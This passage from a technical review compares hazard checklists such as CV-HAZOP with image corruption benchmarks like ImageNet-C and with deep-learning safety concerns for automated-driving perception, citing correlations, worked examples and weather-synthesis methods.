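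Other systems edit existing footage. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) converts driving videos to fog, rain, snow or midnight. Its evaluation checks the overlap of object boxes and penalises invented content. Box overlap is too coarse a check for some tasks, such as estimating distance from stereo images. If an edit moves a distant car, 40 pixels wide, sideways by one pixel, the boxes still overlap by 39/41, or 95 per cent. But if the car moves in only one image of the stereo pair, its estimated distance can change from 50 metres to 58.

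Methods differ in how much control they give over the severity of the weather. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) offers five named kinds of weather, from sunny to snowy, so a tester cannot set visibility in metres. *WeatherEdit* (2025) uses a diffusion model for the overall look and adds fog, rain or snow of adjustable severity as particles in a 3D scene.

HorizonWeaver also uses a vision-language model to discard local edits that look unrealistic. This filter removes many artefacts, but testers looking for rare hazards should use it with care because it may also discard real hazards that look unrealistic, such as a camera between two facing mirrors (entry 719).

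### Comparing synthetic and real hazards

Zhang and colleagues ran the same five stereo algorithms on their rendered hazards and on the areas they had marked in real photographs, and calculated how well the average disparity errors correlated. (Middlebury has hardly any transparent objects, so they compared transparency on KITTI only.)

| Hazard | Correlation with Middlebury | Correlation with KITTI |
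|---|---|---|
| Shine | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Lack of texture | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Transparency | – | 0.75 |

Zhang and colleagues call this a strong correlation, but with five algorithms a correlation must reach 0.88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The highest correlation also depends on DispNetC, which did best on blank areas in both the rendered scenes and Middlebury. The other four networks had almost identical errors on Middlebury, between 7.95 and 8.12 pixels. Without DispNetC, the published errors give a correlation of −0.13.

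The value for blank areas in KITTI is low partly because the rendered walls lack texture to a different degree. Using walls with a moderate lack of texture instead of an extreme one raises the value from 0.16 to 0.54.

Rendered scenes can also favour the wrong algorithm. On the shiniest rendered television screen, MC-CNN got 59.6 per cent of the pixels wrong, while another algorithm, CoR, got 27.6 per cent wrong. On the shiny areas of KITTI, MC-CNN did slightly better than CoR, with 21.2 per cent wrong against 23.4. MC-CNN used settings prepared for KITTI, which may explain the reversal.

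Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a similar comparison for semantic segmentation. They took networks trained on Cityscapes and scored them on Cityscapes pictures with 15 standard synthetic distortions, and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across the networks, the average score on the distorted pictures had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on the real ones. Individual hazards varied much more:

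| Synthetic distortion | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A frost pattern laid over the image predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. This may be because the synthetic fog is a cloud pattern that ignores depth, but the study did not test a depth-dependent version. The result for night is less surprising, since the brightness distortion makes images lighter.

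These correlations only compare how the networks rank. Even if the rankings matched perfectly, a network could lose more or less performance in real snow than in synthetic snow, so a developer can use the snow test to choose between networks but not to estimate an error rate.

Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on pictures with synthetic fog added, then trained them further on real fog from a set of 1,140 pictures. With the usual settings, these detectors did worse than one trained on the real pictures alone, apparently because they retained patterns learned from the synthetic fog. Raising the learning rate tenfold, which lets new examples change the network more, made them better than the detector trained only on real pictures by up to 0.0117 in mean average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1. This gain is tiny and comes from a single training run and a test set of roughly 170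 pictures.

### When a synthetic test misleads

A vision program may fail on an altered picture because of the alteration rather than the hazard, as may have happened with the aircraft detector above cities without haze. One check is to run a picture through the editing program with the hazard set to zero. If the errors still increase, the editing program has introduced an artefact.

Labels can also mark objects that the added fog has hidden. Mohamed and Huang kept the original object boxes unchanged in all their foggy pictures, some of which have a visibility of 50 metres. At that visibility, *t* for an object 100 metres away is 0.05², or 0.0025. Even a black car against a white wall would then differ from the wall by less than one brightness level out of 255, so the picture contains practically no trace of the car. *FogDrive* likewise notes that fog can push distant vehicles below what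 the sensor can resolve. A detector that reports nothing there is correct about the picture but is scored as missing the car, and training on such labels rewards guessing. Testers can leave these boxes out when they score the detector, but should keep them when they judge the whole vehicle, because it must drive slowly enough for a car it cannot yet detect.

Some synthetic hazards have strengths that rarely or never occur. Agnihotri and colleagues used the middle of five levels because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong. These levels have no physical unit, so nobody can look up how often they occur on a road. Visibility in metres avoids this problem. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* uses 30, 50 and 75 metres, which correspond to β of about 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04.

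Adding fog of a realistic density to a sunny picture can still produce an unrealistic scene. The picture keeps its hard shadows near the camera and its ordinary traffic, whereas real fog softens shadows and reduces traffic. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) observes that drone research mostly uses synthetic fog as a disturbance rather than as a rigorously validated model of the environment.

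Murschitz and colleagues recommend starting by running the program on real and synthetic pictures, then adjusting the synthetic ones until the program behaves similarly on both. This requires at least a few recordings of the hazard, so entries that nobody has filmed are also the hardest to check.

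## Hazard catalogues compared with image corruption benchmarks

An image corruption benchmark is a test set made by distorting existing labelled pictures in fixed ways at graded strengths. It needs no new recordings or labels, so it costs far less than filming or rendering the situations in a hazard checklist. The best-known example, ImageNet-C, has 15 kinds of distortion. They represent noise, blur and compression fairly well, but none of them adds a mirror, a glass door or a second lamp.

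### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distorted the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection in which each image has one of 1,000 labels. They used three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects and four digital effects, each at five strengths, which gives 75 distorted versions of every image. Some distortions vary at random. The fog, for example, is different in each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these distortions because they want to measure how a model performs on distortions that were not in its training data.

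The score starts from the error rate, the share of pictures that a model labels wrongly. For each distortion, a tester adds up the model's error rates at the five strengths and divides the sum by that of AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as the reference:

corruption error = (model's errors at strengths 1 to 5) / (AlexNet's errors at strengths 1 to 5)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 ratios. Without the division, distortions that are hard for every model would dominate the average.

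Here is an example with two distortions. All the error rates are invented and in per cent.

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, model | 15 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 300 |
| Noise, reference | 35 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 92 | 98 | 400 |
| Brightness, model | 15 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 100 |
| Brightness, reference | 35 | 36 | 38 | 40 | 42 | 44 | 200 |

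The corruption errors are 300/400 = 75 per cent for noise and 100/200 = 50 per cent for brightness, so the mCE is 62.5 per cent. This looks like a robust model, but it was already much better than the reference on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative version, which subtracts the clean error at each strength. For noise this gives

(300 − 5 × 15) / (400 − 5 × 35) = 225 / 225 = 100 per cent,

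and for brightness 25/25, also 100 per cent. The distortions add as many errors to the model as to the reference.

Real networks showed the same pattern in 2019. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9 per cent on clean pictures, against AlexNet's 43.5, and an mCE of 76.7, which is an average of ratios to AlexNet's error, not an error rate. *VITA* (2022) lists AlexNet's average error for each distortion, from 56.5 per cent for brightness to 92.3 for impulse noise. Combined with the ratios, these figures give average error rates on distorted pictures of about 61 per cent for ResNet-50 and 79 per cent for AlexNet. ResNet-50's relative score was roughly 105 per cent, meaning that distortion added slightly more to its error rate than to AlexNet's.

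The average also obscures large differences between corruptions. By the same conversion, ResNet-50's error was about 32 per cent for brightness and 77 per cent for impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over distortions weighted by their real-world frequency, but the mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, so the three kinds of noise together count three times as much as fog, whether the camera is in a dark warehouse or on a coastal road.

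A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether a model's predictions are stable. It turns each picture into a sequence of more than 30 frames with small changes, such as a slight tilt, and measures how often the predicted label changes between frames, which is called the flip probability. If a sequence has 31 frames and the label changes three times, the flip probability is 3/30, or 10 per cent. ImageNet-P comes closer to the temporal hazards that the stereo audits left out, and an unstable classification was part of the failure in the Tempe crash. However, a model that gives the same wrong label in every frame has a flip probability of zero.

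### Fifteen distortions in the catalogue's terms

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) mapped ImageNet-C to CV-HAZOP in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, using the catalogue to decide which image distortions matter for safety. They first dropped entries about the algorithm, the number of cameras and time, since altering a single image cannot represent these, and kept 954 of 1,470. For each distortion, they then identified, in order, the corresponding location, the parameter it affects and the guideword that describes the change. Defocus blur, for example, reduces the camera's focus and matches entry 1018.

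Their online supplement, *Transformations Collection*, assigns the distortions as follows. It treats the camera as one location, the observer. The causes in the middle column come from Hendrycks and Dietterich.

| Distortion | Typical cause | Location and parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Low light | Observer, quality |
| Shot noise | The discrete nature of light | Observer, quality |
| Impulse noise | Bit errors | Observer, quality |
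| Defocus blur | Poor focus | Observer, focusing |
| Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | Observer, focusing |
| JPEG compression | Lossy storage | Observer, quantisation or sampling |
| Frosted glass blur | Frosted windows or panels | Medium, texture |
| Snow | Snowfall | Medium, texture |
| Frost | Ice on a lens or window | Medium, texture |
| Fog | Fog | Medium, texture |
| Brightness | Daylight | Medium, transparency |
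| Contrast | Lighting and the object's colour | Light sources, intensity |
| Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards an object | Not applicable |
| Elastic transformation | Stretched or squeezed regions | Not applicable |
| Pixelation | Enlarging a small picture | Not applicable |

Several assignments are debatable. If brightness varies with daylight, it belongs with the light sources. Ice on a lens is an optomechanical fault. The catalogue lists the effects of density fluctuations under the texture of the medium, so elastic transformation would belong there if it represents hot air shimmering above a road. But none of these changes would put a distortion under "object" or "objects".

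The 2017 stereo checklist gives only a rough idea of how much is missing, because its 117 entries are specific to one task.

| Location | Entries in the stereo checklist | Distortions in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources | 19 | 1 |
| Medium | 10 | 5 |
| Object | 25 | 0 |
| Objects | 29 | 0 |
| Observer (both parts) | 34 | 6 |
| No location | – | 3 |

Nearly half of the stereo entries concern objects or the relations between them, and ImageNet-C has no distortion for either. A program that distorts finished pictures can imitate, at least roughly, what happens to light on the way to the camera and inside it. But it has no information about the scene itself, such as the lamps and surfaces involved in glare.

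Many hazards in the catalogue's section on light sources depend on such information. In entries 6 and 7 of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, mirrors create the appearance of additional lamps, so an algorithm may misjudge where the light comes from or detect lamps that do not exist. In entry 23, a lamp is so near that shadows in the same scene point in different directions. In entry 126, a strong lamp outshines a weak one that the algorithm may need to find, such as a bicycle light beside a car's headlamps. In entry 51, the light comes from behind the camera, shadows are short, and the algorithm may miss transparent objects. The mapping assigns only one distortion to light sources, a change in the picture's overall contrast, which reproduces none of these hazards.

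Repeated patterns and reflections are missing too, unless the original photographs contain them. A benchmark that only distorts pictures does not add a row of railings, identical windows, or a shop window that reflects the street.

Adding more distortions of the same type does not close the gap. *Transformations Collection* also lists 39 distortions from Albumentations, a software library for altering training pictures, and assigns none of them to "object" or "objects". It excludes the library's artificial shadows because they are unrealistic, and inverted pictures because inversion has no continuous range of strengths. The stereo checklist includes a negative image from one camera (entry 1261). This fault is either present or absent, so a method that requires graded strengths will miss it and faults like it.

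### How strong is strong enough?

The five corruption strengths in ImageNet-C are fixed settings in a program. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, omits strength 5 because it often hides the object the model is supposed to recognise. The original label then no longer matches what is visible in the image, much as a bounding box no longer matches when artificial fog hides the car inside it.

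Hu and colleagues set the strength of the distortions by experiment. Their rule is that if a change does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the program's either. They showed about 2,000 people pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. For each of eight distortions, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people answered for each picture.

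They measured visual change on a scale from 0 to 1:

visual change = 1 − VIF.

VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives. The scale of visual change is set to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. The tolerated range ends where people's accuracy drops significantly. For defocus blur it extended to 0.98, so people could still recognise cars in very blurred pictures. It extended to 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.87 for brightness and 0.84 for frost, but only to 0.48 for random colour changes.

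ImageNet-C's brightness changes go beyond the range people tolerated, while its Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost do not reach its limit. The tasks differ, which may explain why *SwordBench* excludes strength 5 even though people tolerated stronger noise, blur and frost. A blurred outline may be enough to decide whether there is a car, but not to tell apart many kinds of object.

The choice of range can change how models rank. On JPEG-compressed images, the model RLAT ranked first of seven on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with very small images, but fifth for accuracy within the human range. (The paper's text places it last, which its table does not support.) Hu and colleagues also measured how often a model gives the same answer before and after an image is altered. This measure needs no ground truth, so testers could use it for hazards that the stereo audits had to reject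 for lack of reference data. However, a model that is consistently wrong would pass.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. That result says little about the models, because the test is extremely strict. For ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, and the uncertainty was 0.61 points. A model passes only if

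loss + 1.645 × uncertainty ≤ 0.

A model that lost nothing would still score 1.0 and fail if the uncertainty were the same. The size of each loss is more informative. Most losses on ImageNet images were below half a percentage point, while one loss on the tiny CIFAR-10 images reached 8 points.

Human tolerance is also an incomplete standard for a vehicle. The rule sets no requirement for conditions in which people cannot recognise a car, but an automated vehicle in very dense fog still has to detect that its camera is useless. The negative tests in WildDash address that situation.

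### Successors for driving

ImageNet-C tests whether a model can name the main object in a picture, which is far from what driving requires. Agnihotri and colleagues report that Michaelis and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's 15 distortions to Cityscapes and two general image collections. Cityscapes-C contains street scenes, but it has the same distortions and the same gaps in coverage.

Other successors use different distortions. 3D Common Corruptions accounts for scene depth, so an effect can grow with distance, as the guideword "remote" requires for fog. OpticsBench simulates lens aberrations, which extends coverage of the optomechanics. Suites for multi-sensor vehicles distort camera and LiDAR data, and the joint risk analysis of these two sensors by Zendel, Huemer and colleagues could serve as a checklist for them.

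ACDC, by Sakaridis and colleagues, contains real night and bad-weather scenes with no artificial effects. Its pictures come from regions similar to those in Cityscapes. Real pictures can include hazards that nobody planned, such as headlamps reflected on a wet road. But ACDC sorts its pictures by condition, so a developer who wants to know how a network handles those reflections would first have to find and mark them. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that ACDC leaves out many other conditions.

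Some of the old distortions are less useful for testing newer image models. In *SwordBench*, the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, visibly fell under Gaussian noise from strength 3 and under shot noise from strength 4. Of the 19 distortions tested (the original 15 and four extras), only these two had a consistent effect across different versions of the model. The experiment covers only a few concepts, so it does not show that CLIP is safe from fog or blur in traffic. Even so, a developer should check which distortions still affect a current model before averaging its results over all of them.

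### Do the scores predict performance in real conditions?

The best evidence for corruption benchmarks is the correlation of 0.759 that Agnihotri and colleagues found between networks' average scores on Cityscapes-C and their scores on ACDC. A network's worst score among the 15 distortions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average did. This is useful for safety work, where one severe failure matters more than a good average. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that comparing networks doesn't require photographs of real bad weather, because synthetic distortions are a reliable substitute.

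*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) draws the same conclusion but adds no independent support, because it uses the same comparison, with networks trained on Cityscapes and tested at strength 3.

Their results for individual conditions are a good reason to keep photographing bad weather. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. This share is 58 per cent for the averages and 75 per cent for synthetic and real snow, but only 12 per cent for fog and 7 per cent for the brightness distortion and real night. A developer choosing a network for a foggy port would therefore learn very little from its score on synthetic fog.

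*Transformations Collection* puts fog and frost under the same location and parameter, but frost predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. Two distortions in the same place in the catalogue are therefore not interchangeable as tests. Hu and colleagues, however, tested only one distortion per catalogue entry, and frost is the only one of their eight that belongs to the texture of the medium.

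Even the correlation of 0.759 may have little to do with robustness. A strong network usually does well on every test, including clean images, so clean accuracy alone might predict the ACDC score nearly as well. The published correlations do not separate the two effects. Comparing networks with equal scores on clean Cityscapes images would show whether the corruption score still predicts which does better on ACDC.

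The comparison also covers only weather and darkness. ACDC has no real pictures to match the distortions that most clearly correspond to effects inside a camera, such as sensor noise, poor focus and compression. A test with worn lenses and cheap sensors could give better or worse results than the fog test.

Robustness can fail to transfer even between synthetic effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. A high score after training on corrupted images may therefore mean only that the training images resembled the test images. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) introduced 30 further distortions, including warping, colour shifts and objects that obscure the view, to build a test set deliberately unlike ImageNet-C. If a model improves on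 ImageNet-C but not on such a dissimilar set, the improvement is probably specific to ImageNet-C.

### Dividing the work

A corruption suite works best for measuring how much of a known effect a program can tolerate. Each distorted picture has a clean original, so the difference in the result comes from the distortion. For example, a detector might find 900 of 1,000 pedestrians in sharp pictures. After blurring, it might lose 60 of them and find 10 it had missed, a net loss of 5 percentage points. The location, weather and pedestrians are the same in both sets, whereas the blurred and sharp frames in WildDash show different scenes. The tester can then repeat the run at ten more blur strengths overnight without labelling any more pictures.

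Entry 1018 of the hazard catalogue lists poor focus but gives no amount of blur, and Zendel and colleagues suggest recording only whether each hazard is present in a test case. The catalogue is therefore more useful for choosing which distortions to test than for setting their severity. For a camera behind a windscreen, it gives a physical reason to include frost. It also gives a reason to leave some distortions out, such as JPEG compression if the camera sends uncompressed data to the program.

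A team can therefore use a hazard catalogue and a corruption benchmark together. It adapts the catalogue to its task, then marks the entries that an image corruption can represent. For defocus (entry 1018), it increases the blur until the detector fails and asks the lens supplier whether heat or vibration could put the lens that far out of focus. If so, the entry becomes a numerical requirement. No setting in a corruption suite can reproduce a large shop window close to the camera (entry 706), so the team has to film or render one.

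## Optical hazards and failures specific to learned perception

A neural network can also fail on a sharp, well-lit picture. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its answers fit a collection of labelled examples. If none of these shows a person on an electric scooter, the network may misjudge one even when the image is clear. Most CV-HAZOP entries concern light, objects and cameras, and only the "algorithm" location deals with the vision program itself.

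*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2024) explains how visual hazards and weaknesses in the network combine to cause failures. The paper follows the vocabulary of ISO 21448 and uses "safety concern" to mean the source of a weakness in the network. The weakness has no effect until a triggering condition activates it and the network gives a wrong output. In one example, the training images included nothing like a particular sign that orders drivers to stop, so the network does not recognise the sign and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also orders a stop, the car stops anyway. Visual hazards can be triggering conditions, while the weakness comes from the network's data, training or design.

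### The "algorithm" location

In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, the algorithm location runs from row 1277 to row 1469. These 193 rows, some of which only refer to others, are about 13 per cent of the catalogue's 1,470. They fall under six parameters:

| Parameter | Rows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (the program's settings) | 20 | A threshold is too high (1278) |
| History | 37 | The program uses old data from its last run (1307) |
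| Models | 52 | A trained model covers too few variants of a task (1353) |
| Calibration | 38 | The calibration object is closer than assumed, so distances are wrong (1407) |
| Real-time performance | 17 | Now and then a result arrives too late (1427) |
| Runtime environment | 29 | The wrong version of a process starts (1456) |

The analysts wrote these rows for vision algorithms in general. Many suit conventional programs with hand-chosen settings, such as a single brightness threshold for separating objects from the background (row 1366). A few concern older hardware, such as a processor without a mathematical coprocessor (row 1429) or an analogue television signal (row 1448).

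"Model" here means any description of the world that a program relies on, including a formula for how objects move. Only ten of the 52 rows on models mention training or learning, but the guidewords led the analysts to several problems that machine-learning engineers would recognise. "More" led them to overfitting, in which a model is so specific that it fits noise as if it were signal (1344). "Before" led them to training that stops too early (1378), and "reverse" led them to training data in which good cases count as bad (1355).

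Row 1380 describes a system that keeps learning in use and eventually treats a recurring critical situation as normal. This is relevant to carmakers that retrain their networks on recordings from the road. For example, cars may repeatedly pass a half-hidden pedestrian whom the software misses. If the program that automatically labels the recordings also misses her, the network learns from recordings wrongly labeled as containing no pedestrian.

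The rows around "models are incomplete" (1350 to 1354) come closest to the typical weakness of a learned system. They cover missing situations, wrong defaults that fill the gaps, and too few variants of a task, but only in general terms. An analyst can find specific variants in the object entries, which list unusual sizes, orientations, textures and reflections. For lorries, the analyst can ask how many training pictures show one on its side, one with a photograph of a forest printed on it, or one with a polished steel tank. If the answer is none, the analyst has found a gap without running the network.

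### Failures in clear pictures

Abrecht and colleagues write that many detection datasets do not contain electric scooters, so a network trained on such data would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. That label may be good enough for deciding whether to brake, but not for predicting where the rider will be. In two seconds, a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers less than 3 metres, while a scooter at 20 kilometres an hour covers 11. Catalogue entry 552 (unusual objects in the scene) would prompt an analyst to look for such cases, but the analyst would still have to think of scooters. Entries 346 and 355 address unfamiliar poses more specifically, covering objects in unusual orientations and objects that can face any way. AIT exposed this kind of failure in rendered tests of a home robot, which found a box in only a few orientations.

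Networks can also rely on an object's surroundings to recognise it. Abrecht and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers pasted a guitar onto a photograph of a monkey. The network then detected a person, probably because the training pictures showed guitars mostly with people. A network might also recognise cars partly by the road beneath them, and an ordinary test set would not reveal this because nearly all its cars stand on roads. Several catalogue entries would lead an analyst to test for this reliance on surroundings. Entry 588 covers an algorithm that relies on objects being in certain positions relative to one another and fails when they are elsewhere. Entry 452 covers a texture that resembles the outline of another object, such as a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van.

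Wrong answers are more dangerous when the network reports high confidence in them. Many classifiers turn their internal scores *z* into percentages with the softmax function:

*p*(class *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the classes that the network knows. Suppose that it knows only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and that a boat has fallen off a trailer. With scores of 4, 1 and 0, the network reports a car with 94 per cent confidence. This only means that the boat looks more like a car than like a pedestrian or a cyclist. The three percentages must add up to 100, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Abrecht and colleagues therefore warn against reading softmax values as the probability of being right. Engineers can calibrate a network so that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct, but the calibration gets worse on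 data unlike the training data, where a warning would be most useful.

Training affects how a network responds to such inputs. On WildDash's negative tests, the network trained on 18,000 Mapillary pictures did much better than the one trained on Cityscapes. Catalogue entry 1363, "wrong probabilities used", would prompt an analyst to check the confidence values, though it does not mention inputs outside the known classes.

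The catalogue is less helpful with detections that come and go between frames. Suppose a detector reports every object with a confidence of at least 0.50, and its confidence for one pedestrian in four successive frames is 0.51, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.48. The pedestrian disappears twice, although the picture and the network's scores have hardly changed. Abrecht and colleagues class this as a form of brittleness and note that it causes difficulties for the tracking software that receives the detections. Under the algorithm location, the catalogue lists other causes of unstable results, such as an oscillating setting (1289), a late process (1427) or lost ticks of a clock (1461). Entry 1349 mentions a loss of consistency between frames, but gives redundant models as the cause. An analyst would be more likely to find this failure with the guideword "intermittent", which Molloy and McDermid added for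 perception.

Adversarial patterns are changes that somebody has calculated in order to make a network fail. In another example from Abrecht and colleagues, a patch in the scene makes a detector consistently miss a stop sign. A test with random noise is a poor substitute. Take a very simple classifier that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by one brightness level in the direction of its weight, the score shifts by

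10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

If every pixel instead changes by one level at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is

√10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1,

a hundred times smaller. Real networks are more complicated, but they too can withstand random noise and still fail on a calculated pattern. Catalogue entry 446 covers misleading texture and might lead a tester to put stickers on a stop sign. Arbitrary stickers would probably do little harm, however, and none of the 193 algorithm rows mentions a deliberate attack.

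Finally, labels may be wrong or inconsistent. Entry 1365 names label noise in the training data and would prompt an analyst to look for it, but it does not mention errors in the *test* labels, which can hide the effect of an optical hazard. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, and the annotators and the detector miss the same 50 in glare. If the detector finds 930 of the other 950, its published detection rate is 97.9 per cent, but its true rate is 93.0 per cent. If a better detector found some of the overlooked pedestrians, those detections would be counted as false alarms. Small amounts of noise in the training labels may even help a network generalise, according to Abrecht and colleagues, but that does not apply to test labels.

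### The same glare in different networks

CV-HAZOP defines a hazard as a loss of information. A clear picture of a scooter loses no information before it reaches the network, so nobody could identify the hazard from the image alone. Glare, by contrast, can destroy information. If it turns every pixel of a pedestrian white, no network can find her from those pixels. Most glare leaves some detail, and what a network does with that detail depends on its design and training.

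MC-CNN and CoR, two of the stereo algorithms that Zhang and colleagues tested, responded very differently to the same shiny television screen. Training also makes a difference. Further training on WildDash 2 frames more than halved one network's loss from overexposure but hardly changed its loss from windscreen effects. The test frames were the same before and after, so inspecting them would not have revealed this change in severity.

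For a given network, the overall error rate is

error rate = Σ (share of frames with condition *c*) × (error rate under condition *c*).

A catalogue helps an analyst list the conditions. Their frequency comes from driving data, and the error rates come from tests of the particular network. In the following example, all figures are illustrative and 2 per cent of the frames contain strong glare:

| | Misses in glare | Misses elsewhere | Misses overall |
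|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 40% | 1% | 1.8% |
| Network B | 5% | 3% | 3.0% |

Network A has the better average, but it misses two in five pedestrians when the sun is low. Zendel notes in his dissertation that common cases in the test data affect the result more than rare ones. Which network is safer depends on what else happens in the low-sun frames. If the car has a radar that works in glare, A may be the better choice.

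Rarity is also a poor guide to difficulty. Abrecht and colleagues point out that not every rare case is difficult, even if the training data contained no examples of it, and that some cases, such as an almost completely hidden pedestrian, are hard for any single sensor. More training images would help little there, so the developer would need another sensor or a lower speed.

### Fourteen safety concerns

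Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen safety concerns in four groups. Experts in automated driving and AI safety developed the list by discussing and refining an earlier one with nine concerns. Like CV-HAZOP, it rests on expert judgment, and the paper has no experiments. The table compares the concerns, in shortened form, with the catalogue. "None" means that none of the 193 algorithm rows clearly matches the concern.

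| Group | Safety concern | Closest catalogue entries | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open world | Nobody can specify the driving conditions in full detail | – | None |
| Open world | The data do not cover all the conditions | Too few variants of a task (1353) | Direct |
| Open world | The world changes over time | Ageing sensor (1239), fading colours (441) | Partial |
| Data | Test data leak into development | – | None |
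| Data | Labels are poor | Label noise (1365) | Direct |
| Data | Data are biased | Single event learned as typical (1374) | Partial |
| Data | Development data differ from data in use | Model does not fit the environment (1339) | Direct |
| Network | Design and training choices have side effects | Missing regularisation (1357), training stopped too early (1378) | Partial |
| Network | Estimates of uncertainty are unreliable | Incorrect confidences (1363) | Direct |
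| Network | Small changes in the input alter the output | Many scene and camera entries | Partial |
| Network | People cannot follow how the network reaches its answers | – | None |
| Evaluation | Intended, specified and actual behaviour differ | – | None |
| Evaluation | Average scores ignore safety | – | None |
| Evaluation | Behaviour in rare cases is unknown | Unusual objects (552), unusual orientations (346) | Partial |

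By this count, four concerns have a direct match, five have a partial match and five have none. Some verdicts are debatable. For example, a lenient analyst might accept entry 1356, "inadequate model assumptions", as a partial match for the gap between intended and actual behaviour.

The five concerns without a match are all about what developers can know or measure, whereas the catalogue traces information through a running system. Leakage is the clearest case. If neighbouring frames of one video end up in both the training set and the test set, the network works no worse on the road, but its test score is too high. Leakage can also spoil a hazard audit. If the test image for a glare entry was recorded half a second after a training frame, the network might pass because it had practically seen the picture before. In Cityscapes, each city appears in only one part of the dataset, which reduces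 this risk.

Safety-agnostic scoring also affects training. A common training measure, cross-entropy, penalises each answer by −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the correct class is "person" and the network gives it 10 per cent, the penalty is 2.3, whether the other 90 per cent went to "cyclist" or to "road". In driving, mistaking a person for road is far worse than mistaking a person for a cyclist. Developers can give such errors more weight, but Abrecht and colleagues warn that such design decisions may have side effects, and they ask for evidence that each decision was sensible or necessary.

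The gaps are even larger when the catalogue's entries are matched to the fourteen concerns. No concern is specific to the light sources, medium, objects or camera, because glare or fog counts in this scheme as a trigger, not a source of weakness. Someone working only from the concerns would learn that the network may be brittle, but not that a wet road can reflect headlamps. Even within the algorithm location, the catalogue covers faults such as a setting in the wrong units (1284) or a corrupted memory (1449), which Abrecht and colleagues exclude by assuming an otherwise fault-free system. They do include slow networks, since a late prediction can have the same effect as a wrong one.

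Their list covers only perception networks that learn from labelled data or by similar methods and work without a feedback loop. They note that end-to-end driving, in which a learned model goes from sensor data to driving decisions, brings further challenges. One is that an error changes the next picture. If glare makes such a model steer 1 degree off course for one second at 20 metres a second, the car moves about 35 centimetres sideways. The model then sees the road from a position that may be rare in its training data, and it could make a larger error there even if the glare has gone. Testing for this requires a simulator or a real car rather than a set of still pictures, because the camera's view must respond to the steering.

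### Whether learned systems need a separate analysis

The CV-HAZOP team has argued that its method applies to learned systems. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger wanted the results to suit many vision systems. Zendel and his co-authors (2017) claimed in their paper on the second stereo audit that the method works for "basically all" vision algorithms and for choosing training data. In a talk abstract on the Naver Labs Europe website, Zendel wrote that deep learning and classical algorithms need comparable scrutiny when people create test datasets.

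The main advantage of a scene-based list is that it stays valid when the network changes. A developer may retrain a network every few weeks, but low sun and reflections in shop windows will still occur. A list of one network's known weaknesses could be out of date after the next training run. Developers can also reuse the scene-based list's test pictures after retraining and compare the old and new results to see whether anything has become worse.

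One of Abrecht and colleagues' arguments for their approach also applies to CV-HAZOP, although they do not discuss it there. Different weaknesses can lead to the same wrong output and need different remedies. If a network misses a stop sign because of a calculated patch, training on such patches may help. If it misses the sign because the design is new, the developer needs pictures of that design. An analyst with only a list of scenes would record two missed signs and might order more pictures of stop signs for both. Some remedies also conflict. Adversarial training can lower performance on ordinary pictures or make a network less robust to certain image corruptions, so an analyst who looks at one weakness at a time could approve a change that makes another worse.

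The fourteen concerns are too general to test directly, which is an equally serious limitation. "Brittleness" covers fog, noise, stickers and flickering detections without specifying any test pictures. Like scene-based lists, the concerns are independent of the model, since Abrecht and colleagues deliberately kept them general enough to reuse across projects. The more important difference is that scene entries require test pictures and the network's output, which an outside tester can often obtain, while checking for leakage, poor labels or a badly chosen penalty requires access to the training data and the development process. A carmaker that buys a finished perception system may not have that access and would have to demand it in the contract.

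The evidence favours doing both. A scene-based list is the better source of test images, but five of the fourteen concerns have no match in the algorithm location, and several others have only a vague match.

### How practitioners combine the methods

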